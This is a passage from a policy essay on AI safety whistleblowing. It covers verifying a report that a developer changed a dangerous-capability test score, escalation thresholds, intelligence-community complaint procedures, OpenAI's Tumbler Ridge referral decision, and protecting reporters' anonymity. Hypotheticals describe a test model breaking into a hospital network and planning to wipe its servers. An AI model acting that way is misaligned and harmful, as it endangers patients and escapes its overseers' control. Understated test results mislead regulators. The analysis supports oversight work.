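- In the other examination, a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for clearing trades replied that his account showed no activity for the period in question. The official who received the reply did not pursue it, and the examiners said they never saw it.

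The two examination teams worked in different offices and did not know about each other until Madoff told one of them. They accepted his answers even when those answers seemed implausible. Both teams concentrated on front-running, trading ahead of a client's order to profit from it. One supervisor explained this focus by saying "that was the area of expertise for my crew", according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*. The team that investigated Markopolos's 2005 complaint also had little relevant experience, and quickly became sceptical of an analysis it did not fully understand.

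Lack of expertise does not explain everything. Not sending the request was partly a failure of effort, and not sharing the reply was a failure of communication. But the SEC had access to data that could have exposed the fraud, held by both the clearing house and the industry regulator. Examiners who understood Ponzi schemes would have known to ask for it, and would have been alarmed to hear that the account was inactive.

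### Research on how reliable reports are

Researchers rarely know whether a report was true, so they study what happened after someone made it. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) compared American enforcement cases that involved an employee whistleblower with cases that did not. Cases with a whistleblower led to larger penalties and longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. This suggests that insiders supply useful evidence, although employees may also be more likely to report the worst frauds. Every case in the study reached enforcement, so we can't use it to estimate how many reports were wrong.

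*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is the largest study of reports inside companies. It analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that used their reporting systems more tended to face fewer lawsuits. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less in total settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. In their summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch conclude that more reports do not necessarily mean more problems.

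A board should therefore not treat a rise in AI safety reports as proof that its models have become more dangerous. But the study doesn't establish that the hotlines prevented the lawsuits, since a well-run company may have both a busy hotline and fewer disputes. It also provides little evidence of whether individual reports were true, because the employer decided the outcome of each one.

According to JD Supra's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*, the data came from NAVEX, a company that sells hotline systems. NAVEX benefits from evidence that such systems work, and other researchers can't easily check its proprietary data. Its benchmark reports, the usual source for comparisons of named and anonymous reports, have generally shown that employers substantiate a larger share of named reports. Investigators often can't question anonymous reporters, as with the vague complaint about Quad Cities,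 and employers may be less inclined to believe them, so the difference doesn't mean that anonymous reporters are less honest.

### What it takes to check a claim about an AI model

An inspector who wants to check a report about a cracked pipe can go and look. A claim about an AI model usually requires four things:

- Access to the exact version of the model that the developer tested. The public version may have had further training or extra safeguards.
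- The original logs, including the model's full answers, the score for each one, and a history of who changed what and when.
- The test records, such as the instructions, the tools and time the model had, the scoring rules, and the result that would have counted as dangerous.
- People who can interpret all this. A test about biological weapons needs a biologist as well as someone who understands AI evaluation.

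Evaluators working inside a company may have some of this access.

Suppose the engineer's test consisted of 100 tasks. The original log says that the model completed 62, and the release documents say 41. The report then involves four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | What would verify it |
|---|---|
| The two figures differ. | The original log and the release documents |
| Someone changed the result after the test. | The history of the file, with times and user accounts |
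| The change had no legitimate reason. | Notes from the time, the scoring rules, and interviews |
| The model is more capable than the company said. | A fresh look at the answers, and probably a new test |

An investigator could prove the first two claims and still find that the company had done nothing wrong. Perhaps the scoring software had counted 21 wrong answers as correct and someone fixed the error.

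Running the test again can help show which of two disputed scores is right, but a model can give different answers to the same question, so a small gap takes more runs to resolve than a large one. On another 100 tasks of the same kind, the model's score would usually fall within about 10 points of its true success rate, whether that is 62% or 41%. A new score of 60% would therefore strongly favour the original figure of 62%. If the disputed figures were 62% and 57%, one more run would not be enough, and the investigator would need roughly 1,500 attempts, or 15 runs of the whole test, assuming that the attempts are independent.

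Even 15 runs would be useless if the scoring software was faulty, because each would repeat the fault. It would be better to start by reading the answers that the company scored differently the second time. If every change went from correct to incorrect, there are only 21, and a qualified expert could probably read them in a day. Even without access to the model, the expert could then tell whether the correction was justified. A new test would still be necessary if someone had removed the answers from the log or if the test had given the model too little time.

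### Whether to ask the company

The company can explain the changed result faster than anyone else. But if a regulator asks about this particular test, whoever changed the result might delete the log, or write a justification and backdate it to before the release. If the regulator doesn't ask, it may never see the evidence, because nearly all of it is on the company's computers.

The NRC's conditions suggest an answer. The engineer doesn't know who altered the result, so the person who would receive the regulator's question might be responsible. The regulator should therefore secure the records before it asks for an explanation:

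1. Find out from the engineer where the log and its history are stored, who can change them, and how soon the company deletes old versions.
2. Look for evidence elsewhere, such as published test results or copies held by an outside evaluator.
3. Order the company to preserve and hand over its dangerous-capability test records, without saying which test prompted the order.
4. Have an expert compare the versions, and then ask the company to account for any difference.

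The last step is necessary even if the records look damning, because the company may have an innocent explanation. An explanation written down before the inquiry began deserves more weight than one that appears afterwards. If people could be harmed within days, the regulator should follow the NRC's approach to an overriding safety issue and contact the company immediately, even though some evidence may disappear.

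The engineer could make tampering easier to detect by computing a hash of the original log and leaving it with a lawyer. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the log's contents. If the company later produced a log with a different hash, the regulator would know it was not the same file, though not what had changed or which version was right. Computing the hash might leave a trace on the company's systems, so the engineer should get legal advice first.

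A hotline can help only with the first two steps, but the European AI Office can legally demand information from developers. A hotline that wants such an authority to act should describe each of its checks instead of calling the report verified. It could write that it has confirmed the reporter's access and seen two different figures, but has not authenticated the log or heard the company's explanation. That would be enough to justify demanding the records, and the authority would know what it still had to prove.

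## When a report must be passed on, and who decides

Suppose the hotline has confirmed that the engineer works on the testing team and has seen both scores, 62 and 41. It could write to a regulator today, wait until an expert has read the log, or do nothing because the engineer has asked it not to act. An escalation threshold is a rule, set before any report arrives, for making that choice. It is based on four factors: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, how soon it would happen, and how well the report has been verified. Triage has already provided a first estimate of the severity and timing.

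Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens if nobody acts. It is easy to confuse with verification, but an expert may have proved that somebody changed the engineer's test result and still have no idea whether the model would ever hurt anyone.

Some thresholds weigh factors such as the severity of the danger and the strength of the evidence together, so a graver danger needs less proof. Others set a minimum for each factor. Minimums are easier to apply when someone has to decide quickly, but a report that misses one is not passed on, however grave the danger.

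### Permission, duty and consent

When a report meets the threshold, the rules may permit or require the recipient to pass it on. Only a requirement makes somebody answerable for staying silent. California, for example, requires frontier developers to tell an authority within 24 hours about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But people under a duty may pass on doubtful reports to protect themselves, and they can't wait until a frightened reporter agrees.

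The reporter's consent also has two parts, one for sharing the facts and one for sharing their name. The engineer might let the hotline tell a regulator that the score changed but refuse to be named, or might agree to be named to one official as long as the company never finds out. A hotline should therefore ask for each kind of consent separately, for each recipient.

### The "urgent concern" procedure

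The US intelligence agencies have a detailed procedure for getting a secret report to people outside the executive branch. It involves the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, and an inspector general, who investigates complaints about them. The current law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, sets out these steps:

1. An employee or contractor sends the inspector general a written complaint and confirms that they intend to report it to Congress.
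2. The inspector general decides whether it is an "urgent concern" and, within 14 days of that confirmation, whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, or doesn't send it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first notify the Director through the inspector general, then obtain and follow the Director's instructions on security.

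An urgent concern is mainly a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law" or deficiency in an intelligence activity that is a matter of national security. Differences of opinion about policy don't count. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require the problem to be time-sensitive, so a grave abuse that ended last year could qualify.

The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days. The inspector general may not reveal the employee's name without consent unless this is unavoidable during an investigation or the recipient is a Justice Department official deciding whether to prosecute.

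The fourth step lets the employee bypass an inspector general who rejects or distorts a complaint but, oddly, not a Director who receives a credible complaint and doesn't pass it on. Courts can't review what either official does under the procedure.

The inspector general received seven complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and sent none of them to the Director or Congress, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Three were neither urgent nor credible, two came from people who weren't eligible to use the procedure, one was still open, and one complainant no longer wished to go to Congress. In that last case the office stopped the procedure but kept reviewing the allegations, so the complainant could keep the matter from going to Congress but couldn't end the inspector general's review.

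### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On 12 August 2019, the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, received a complaint about a telephone call between President Donald Trump and Ukraine's president. White House officials had told the complainant that Trump had pressed the Ukrainian president to help his re-election campaign. Atkinson judged the complaint urgent and credible, and sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire therefore had until 2 September to forward it, but didn't.

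A week after that date, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) told the leaders of the House intelligence committee that the complaint existed, without revealing its contents. He believed Maguire was acting in good faith, but noted that earlier Directors had let complaints go to Congress even when the inspector general had found they were not urgent concerns.

Maguire relied on a legal opinion from the Justice Department. The Office of Legal Counsel's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that a president's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. On this reading, the seven-day deadline had never started. The department instead sent the complaint about the president to its own Criminal Division, which is also part of the executive branch, and the committees that were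 supposed to receive it had not seen it.

Congress received the complaint later that month, after the dispute had become public. The House impeached Trump over the call, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020, as PBS recounted.

ODNI under Gabbard attacked Atkinson's judgment in a strongly partisan press release, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026). It objected that he had interviewed only four people, none with first-hand knowledge of the call, and had never asked for the transcript. These would be serious faults if he had found the allegations true, but he had to decide only whether they appeared credible, within 14 days, and he testified that he had not investigated whether the events took place. A committee that receives such a complaint should therefore investigate it rather than treat it as verified.

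In March 2022, Congress gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* lists this among several changes meant to clarify the procedure. A Director can no longer hold back a complaint by interpreting the term more narrowly than the inspector general does.

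### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The next dispute involved a complaint that no inspector general had found credible. An intelligence employee completed the complaint in May 2025, alleging that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime, both for political purposes. Newsday reported that the first allegation concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence.

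The fullest public chronology is one-sided. It comes from a letter by the complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026), which quotes the inspector general's own account. On 4 June, the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the allegations would amount to an urgent concern if true, but she couldn't determine whether they were credible. Two days later, the complainant asked for the Director's security instructions in order to approach Congress. Johnson's office passed on the request the same day and followed up at least monthly. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still couldn't assess the second. The complainant's lawyers say they learned of this only in February 2026.

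Gabbard gave final approval for the complaint to go to Congress on 30 January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. On 2 February, the new inspector general, Christopher Fox, made it available to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. They could read it but not take notes. Fox didn't think the complaint was an urgent concern, but respected Johnson's decision.

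A credible complaint should reach Congress within 21 days, 14 for the inspector general and seven for the Director. This one took 257 days after the complainant completed it. Gabbard's office denied obstructing it and noted that the law sets no deadline for security instructions, which Whistleblower Aid conceded might be technically correct. Gabbard also said her acting general counsel had never told her about the outstanding request, according to a letter from two senior Democrats published by Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). The complainant still had no instructions on 24 February, the date of the letter. Gabbard's office had also refused to show the Gang of Eight the full underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege, a president's right to withhold some information from Congress.

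Part of the delay may have an innocent explanation, because Fox called the underlying intelligence the most sensitive his office had received with such a complaint. That would explain the hand delivery, but it doesn't explain eight months without instructions well, since the office had delivered another complaint by hand in 2020. The public evidence doesn't establish that Gabbard deliberately blocked the complaint, or that it had merit. By late June an acting director had replaced her (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*), which removed the conflict of interest but didn't close the gap in the law.

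### What a deadline can cure

The two disputes illustrate three ways a gatekeeper with a stake in the outcome can obstruct a report. The gatekeeper can declare it outside the rules, as Maguire did on the Justice Department's advice. They can also leave a necessary request unanswered, or let the report through but withhold the evidence Congress would need to check it. None of this requires bad faith, because an official who serves the person accused, or is that person, may sincerely believe the reasons for caution.

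A deadline mainly helps when a request goes unanswered, and only if something happens when it expires. For example, Congress could let an employee use a standard secure procedure, agreed with the committees in advance, if the Director gives no instructions within seven days. The law already had a deadline in 2019, but Maguire said it did not apply. The remedy for that was to have someone else decide whether it applied. When evidence is withheld, the recipient of the report needs the power to demand documents.

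Congress has partly addressed conflicts of interest at the agency level, where some complaints go to an agency's inspector general and then to the agency's head. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, an agency head who finds that a complaint creates a conflict must return it to the inspector general, who then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence. The rule's weakness is that agency heads judge their own conflicts. No equivalent rule covers complaints that go straight to the Director.

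An AI company could easily repeat these mistakes. Suppose its head of safety must approve every report that goes to the board, and also approved the release of the engineer's model. A seven-day limit helps if the head of safety is busy, but doesn't stop them from dismissing the report on the second day by calling the changed score a routine correction. A report should bypass anyone whose decision it questions, and someone whose decisions are not in question should determine who is bypassed.

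Deadlines also force early judgments. Johnson reached her first finding on the last permitted day and changed part of it five days later. When time runs out, the person checking a report should send it on, state plainly what remains unchecked, and correct that statement if new evidence arrives.

### When ombudspersons, lawyers and therapists may break a confidence

People whose work depends on confidentiality have had to decide when a danger outweighs it. The table compares three American rules. The rule for lawyers is the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, a template that each state adapts. The rule for therapists comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision of the California Supreme Court.

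| Question | Ombudsperson | Lawyer | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| How grave? | Serious harm | Death or substantial bodily harm | Serious violence against another person |
| How likely? | A risk, in the ombudsperson's judgment | Reasonably certain | The patient poses a serious danger, by professional standards |
| How soon? | Imminent | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Permission or duty? | Permission | Permission, though some states impose a duty | Duty to take reasonable steps to protect the victim |

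The *2022 IOA Ombuds Charter* (2022), which governs the International Ombuds Association's own ombudsperson, says that the ombudsperson "may" break confidence in cases involving serious physical harm. An older standard, issued when the body was called the International Ombudsman Association, also required that there be "no other reasonable option". In *Imminent Risk — A Serious Exception to Confidentiality* (Butensky, 2011), a practitioner advised deciding how to apply the exception before a case arises, and found that many cases allowed alternatives to breaking confidence. An ombudsperson might persuade the person whoLSE came to them to speak, or get that person's permission to pass on an anonymous warning. In surveys published by the International Ombudsman Association (2020), many ombudspersons reported having faced what they considered an imminent risk, and they had used many routes to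 get the information to management.

Model Rule 1.6 can allow a lawyer to reveal a danger even if the harm would come years later. In the official comment's example, a client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water, and the lawyer may reveal this if there is a present and substantial risk that people who drink the water will become gravely ill. The lawyer should first try to persuade the client to act, and may reveal no more than necessary. California's version is narrower and covers only criminal acts likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. Several frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where a lawyer who learned of a lethal AI danger that involved no criminal act could not use this exception to confidentiality.

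The *Tarasoff* case began in 1969, when a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police detained the patient at the psychologist's request but soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. The court held that a therapist in this position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her or calling the police.

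The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Tarasoff's killer was the source of both the information and the danger, whereas the engineer is a witness who has done nothing wrong. The lawyers' rule is closer, since it applies to innocent clients too. It would not yet allow disclosure of the altered test, because nobody knows whether the change was a correction, so nobody could call the harm reasonably certain.

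### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible use in furthering violence. After human reviewers examined the account, OpenAI closed it but did not tell the police. Eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the account's owner, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life.

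This case is a rare public example of an AI company setting an escalation threshold, applying it and then changing it. It differs from a staff report because the information came from OpenAI's own observation of a user. OpenAI had not promised to protect a source, and the person it might have exposed was the one suspected of being dangerous.

OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that it had considered a referral, but that the activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, according to press reports summarised in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical article on a law firm's website. OpenAI also argued that referring users too readily could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

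Under the old rule, an account had to meet every part of the threshold before OpenAI would refer it to the police. The possible harm in this case was as grave as it could be, but the reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan, so they did not refer the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Specialists in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. Sam Altman later apologised for OpenAI's failure to alert the police, DW reported.

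The new rule corrects a mistake in reasoning, because a user's failure to mention a date doesn't show that an attack isn't close. According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun revising its criteria months before the letter, so the change was not purely a reaction to the attack. But anyone who applies the new rule to an old case already knows how the case ended. The looser rule will also send officers to the homes of more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Without figures for how many accounts OpenAI refers and how many of those referrals prove justified, outsiders can't judge whether it has struck the right balance. Nor can anyone know whether a police visit in June would have prevented an attack the following February.

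### Passing on a danger against the reporter's wishes

The hardest case for a hotline is a reporter who describes a grave danger, convinces the experts, and then forbids the hotline to tell anyone. The argument for telling an authority anyway has five premises:

1. The hotline has good evidence of a danger that could kill many people.
2. An authority that knew the facts could probably prevent it.
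3. Nothing less drastic would work in time, such as persuading the reporter or finding the same evidence elsewhere.
4. Sharing the facts without the name would do the reporter much less harm than silence would do to others.
5. A promise of confidentiality does not outweigh many lives.

If all five premises hold, the hotline should pass on the facts. It should withhold the reporter's name because of the fourth premise, though in a team of five the facts alone may reveal it.

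Even someone who accepts that lives matter more than promises can object that broken promises also lead to deaths, because later reporters hear about them and keep quiet. Suppose a hotline passes on reports only with the reporter's consent. If 100 people would each report a real and grave danger to it, and 10 of them would refuse consent, the authority hears about 90 dangers. If the hotline overrides refusals, the authority hears about every danger reported, but it gets more warnings than before only if fewer than 10 people stop calling. The people who stop calling will often be those who would have refused consent. If exactly those 10 stop, the authority still hears about 90 dangers, and the hotline can no longer try to persuade the other 10 people to consent.

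Therapy provides some evidence for this worry. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted, at different times, duties like the one in *Tarasoff*. He estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have become less candid, or therapists may have avoided dangerous ones. Homicide rates have many causes, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that a duty to disclose saves lives.

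The best approach is to tell callers about the exception to confidentiality before they report anything. The hotline then breaks no promise by using it, and a nervous caller can keep to general questions. The exception has to be narrow. A hotline for AI workers is meant for reports of serious dangers, so an exception for "serious danger" would cover most of the calls it is set up to receive. A better version would apply only when people are likely to die and no other step could prevent it in time. Two people who have no stake in the company and did not take the call should decide whether to pass the report on and record their reasons.

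Suppose an engineer tells the hotline at six in the evening that a model under internal test has broken into a hospital's network and plans to start wiping its servers at midnight. An expert reads the model's log and finds that the hospital's public booking page has already failed in the way the log describes. The engineer refuses to let the hotline act because only three people can see the log, so acting on it could identify them. All five premises hold in this case, so the hotline should ask once more for permission, tell the engineer what it is about to do, and then call the hospital and the authorities. It should give them the facts they need to stop the attack, but not the log or the engineer's name.

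Now suppose the danger is months away. An expert has established that the change to the engineer's test was wrong and that the model can give real help with a biological weapon. The company plans to release the model in 13 weeks, and the engineer won't let the hotline tell anyone. The third premise fails, because the hotline has time to find the engineer a lawyer, learn which disclosure the engineer fears most, and look for the evidence elsewhere. The hotline should keep its promise for now but set a date for reviewing the decision. If a regulator would need six weeks to obtain the records and act, the hotline has seven weeks to decide.

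If nothing has worked by then, the third premise holds after all. A hotline that announced its exception at the start could pass on the facts if it still judged that people were likely to die. A hotline that promised never to override a refusal would have a weaker case for breaking that promise than on the night of the hospital attack, because the breach of trust would be certain while the harm would still depend on somebody obtaining and misusing the model.

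## How acting on a report can reveal who made it

A regulator can keep an engineer's name secret and still expose the engineer by acting on the report. When inspectors ask for the log of an altered test, the company learns that somebody reported the test, and it already knows who worked on it.

### Who could have made the report

A report's anonymity set is the group of people who, as far as an observer can tell, could have made it. Removing the name from a report helps only if this group is large. NASA can publish a pilot's account without a name because thousands of other pilots fly similar aircraft into the same airports. Removing the name would do little to protect someone who reported the altered test, because only five people worked on it.

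The number of possible sources depends on what the observer knows. If a member of the public reads that some developer changed a test result, the source could be any of several thousand people. The company can narrow this down much further, because its records might show that only three people opened the log after the change and that one of them was on leave when the report must have been sent, leaving two suspects. Neither fact identifies anyone by itself, so a hotline that checks each detail separately can miss the danger of combining them.

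A set can also protect people less than its size suggests. If the engineer asked a manager about the score in March, the company may see a 60% chance that the engineer made the report and a 10% chance for each of the other four suspects. The company's best guess would then probably be right, and a manager doesn't need proof to withhold a promotion. The engineer's colleagues are at risk too, since a manager who guesses wrong may punish someone who reported nothing.

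### How much an inspection gives away

If a regulator inspects only after receiving a report, any inspection proves that somebody reported. If the reporter must be one of five team members, all equally likely to have reported, each has a 20% chance of being the reporter.

Now suppose the regulator also inspects at random. In any quarter there is a 10% chance that someone on the team makes a report, and the regulator always inspects when that happens. In a quarter without a report, it inspects anyway with a probability of 20%. Over 100 quarters it would carry out 10 inspections because of reports and 18 at random (20% of the other 90). A company that sees inspectors arrive should therefore put the chance that someone reported at

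0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.10 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 36%.

Divided among five people, the suspicion is about 7% each, up from at most 2% before the inspectors came. The inspection still reveals something about who made the report, but much less than in the earlier case. The table shows how the result changes with the rate of random inspections.

| Chance of an inspection without a report | Chance that an inspection followed a report | Suspicion of each team member | Inspections per 100 quarters |
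|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20% | 10 |
| 5% | 69% | 14% | 14 or 15 |
| 20% | 36% | 7% | 28 |
| 50% | 18% | 4% | 55 |
| 100% | 10% | 2% | 100 |

The first few random inspections add the most protection. Raising the random inspection rate from zero to 20% takes 18 more inspections and cuts the suspicion of each person by 13 percentage points. Raising it from 50% to 100% takes 45 more inspections and cuts suspicion by less than two points.

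The calculation assumes that at most one person reports, that this person is equally likely to be any of the five team members, and that the company knows how often the regulator inspects. The 10% is partly a guess about the team's mood. If the company already thought there was a 50% chance of a report, perhaps because of an angry meeting, the same inspection would raise that to 83%, or 17% for each person. Random inspections therefore protect people least when the company already expects a report.

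It also assumes that a random inspection looks exactly like one that follows a report, which is harder to arrange. Suppose the company has run 40 dangerous-capability tests and a random inspection examines one of them. The chance that the regulator picks the altered test by luck in a given quarter is 20% ÷ 40, or 0.5%. If inspectors ask for the records of that test, the chance that someone reported is about 96%, and the chance that any given team member made the report is back at 19%. The regulator can restore the protection by asking for the records of all 40 tests on every inspection.

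### Why threats defeat an authority that only follows reports

A manager with something to hide can make threats before anybody reports. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, modelled this as a game with three players. A principal can intervene against misconduct, an agent may misbehave, and a monitor sees what the agent does and can send the principal a message that nobody can verify. The agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

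In the altered-test example, the principal is the regulator, the monitor is the engineer, and the agent might be a head of testing who ordered the change. The head of testing threatens to end the engineer's career if inspectors ever come. If the regulator inspects only after receiving a report, the engineer can prevent an inspection by keeping quiet, and the head of testing never has to carry out the threat. The regulator receives no reports and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

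Random inspections make the threat harder to keep up. If the regulator inspects in 20% of quarters without any report, the head of testing has to punish a silent engineer about once every five quarters or let everyone see that the threat was empty. Dismissing good staff for no reason harms the team and is hard to explain to senior management. A head of testing who can't keep doing that has to threaten less, and some engineers will then report.

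Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that if whoever receives reports responds to them too readily, people stop reporting. The response has to be partly unpredictable, so that the person being reported on can't infer from an intervention what the reporter said. Economists call this garbling, which means deliberately adding randomness to actions or records so that no single one proves a report was made.

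How much the agent learns from an inspection depends on the ratio between the chance of an inspection after a report and the chance without one. In the earlier example these were 100% and 20%, a ratio of five to one. If the regulator halved both, to 50% and 10%, an agent that saw an inspection would still infer a 36% chance that a report had been made. The regulator would carry out only 14 inspections per 100 quarters instead of 28, but it would ignore half of the reports. It could accept that for a minor breach that happens every month, because somebody will probably report it again, but not for a test result that hides a dangerous model. For grave dangers, the regulator should follow up every report and make its inspections unpredictable only by adding extra ones.

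Random inspections work better against dismissals and lawsuits than against punishments that are easy to impose, such as poor performance reviews. A poor review has almost no downside for a manager and is easy to justify, so a manager could give one after every inspection, deserved or not. Inspections would have to be very frequent to make this a burden for the manager.

### Testing garbled answers in Bangladesh

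An organisation can also randomly garble survey answers. In an older method, proposed by the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965, the respondent supplies the randomness. An employee might privately roll a die, answer a harmless question on a 1 or 2, and answer the sensitive one on any other number. Nobody who hears a "yes" can tell which question it answers. But a frightened employee can say "no" whatever the die shows. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, therefore argue that when people fear retaliation, this method is no better than asking directly.

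"Secure Survey Design in Organizations" favours "hard garbling", in which the survey system randomly records some "no" answers as "yes". The employee can't undo this, and anyone whose recorded answer is "yes" can blame the system. Hard garbling did better than direct questions in the paper's laboratory experiments.

The first test in a real workplace took place at two denim factories in Bangladesh. The owner, one of the country's largest clothing producers, suspected it knew of only a small part of the harassment by its managers. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, arranged telephone interviews with 2,245 workers, who knew that senior management would see the overall results. Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

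The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine groups, which combined three changes to the ordinary survey:

- Hard garbling: the system recorded a fifth of "no" answers as "yes". Interviewers explained that a "yes" would always stay a "yes", that at least one in five answers would be recorded that way, and that nobody who said "yes" would therefore be alone. They then checked that the worker had understood.
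- Rapport: the interviewer spent extra time building trust before the sensitive questions.
- Less identifying information: the interviewer didn't ask for the worker's production line or supervisor.

Garbling hides individual answers but still lets researchers estimate the total. Suppose 5 out of 100 workers say "yes". The system changes a fifth of the other 95 answers to "yes", which adds 19, so the records show 24. A researcher who sees 24% subtracts the 20% that would appear if everyone had said "no" and divides by the remaining 80%, which gives 5%. A manager who obtained the records would learn much less about any one worker, since only 5 of the 24 recorded "yes" answers would be real.

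The table shows the effect of garbling on each type of report. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Boudreau and colleagues' standard errors.

| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it in the ordinary survey | Increase with garbling (percentage points) | Plausible range of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 | 0.4 to 8.7 |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 | 0.7 to 8.1 |
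| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 | 1.0 to 8.6 |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment rose to nearly four times their level in the ordinary survey. The ranges are wide, so the true effect might be much smaller or larger, but it is unlikely to be zero for any of the three. Garbling appeared to increase reporting more among men than women, especially for threats, where reports rose 12 points among men and 3 points among women, but the study was too small to be sure of that difference.

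Neither of the other two changes had a clear effect across all types of harassment, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. In an earlier draft, Boudreau and colleagues (2022) found that asking for less identifying information sharply increased reports of threats and physical harassment, but those effects were much weaker in the later analysis. Perhaps workers assumed their employer could identify them anyway, since the interviewer had called them on their own phones.

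Nobody knows how much harassment really took place, so the researchers can't rule out that some of the extra complaints were false. The 2022 draft reports a response rate of 61%. Almost all the others didn't respond because interviewers couldn't reach them by phone, and those workers may have had different experiences. Garbling protects workers only from people who see the records. The interviewer heard the original answer, so workers still had to trust a stranger on the phone.

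Boudreau and colleagues warn that, in the long term, managers might respond to garbling by retaliating more harshly, and workers might learn to accuse managers who have done nothing wrong. A rise or fall in complaints would then be hard to interpret. Drawing on the theory of Chassang and Padró i Miquel, they suggest that an organisation start with few interventions, add randomness until people are willing to complain, and then intervene more often without changing how much each recorded complaint reveals. The experiment didn't test this procedure. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, a registered follow-up, is designed to compare higher and lower rates of garbling at several factories.

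A frontier developer or a regulator could use a garbled survey to ask staff whether anyone had pressed them to change a test result without a recorded reason. With several hundred answers, it could estimate how common such pressure was. It would learn very little about the engineer's team, because if all five members truthfully said "no" and the system independently changed each answer with a probability of 20%, there would still be a 67% chance of at least one recorded "yes". Nobody should be punished because of a recorded "yes". But a regulator could inspect a few of the teams that had one, and the company couldn't tell whether a real complaint had prompted the inspection.

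### Information escrows

Some people would report a danger if they knew a colleague would too. An information escrow keeps a report sealed until a condition set in advance is met. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) discuss using one for reports of sexual harassment and for corporate and public whistleblowing, among other things. For example, a victim of harassment could leave a complaint with instructions to forward it only if the escrow receives another complaint about the same person. This reduces what Ayres and Unkovic call the first-mover disadvantage, the extra risk of speaking up first.

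The arrangement would also help with the engineer's uncertainty, because a matching report would show that someone else close to the test found the change suspicious. Two reports are also more credible when each person filed without knowing about the other than when the second follows a public accusation.

American universities have used an escrow called Project Callisto for reports of sexual assault. It releases a report when a second one names the same attacker. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) says that 13 universities with more than 100,000 students had adopted it. The paper also says that survivors who visited Callisto's website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't, and that students who used Callisto took four months on average to report, down from 11. These figures don't show how much of the difference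 Callisto caused, because someone who visits a reporting website is probably already thinking about reporting.

An organization that holds all the reports is an obvious target. A court could order it to open its files, a thief could copy them, or an executive could pressure its staff. People who suspect any of this won't use it, so their reports won't be there to match with a colleague's.

Arun and colleagues designed an escrow that divides the secret among several independent holders, which could be in different countries. It works in five steps:

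1. Every employee registers in advance, ideally on joining the company, and receives a few single-use digital keys. Because everyone registers, registration doesn't suggest that a person has something to report.
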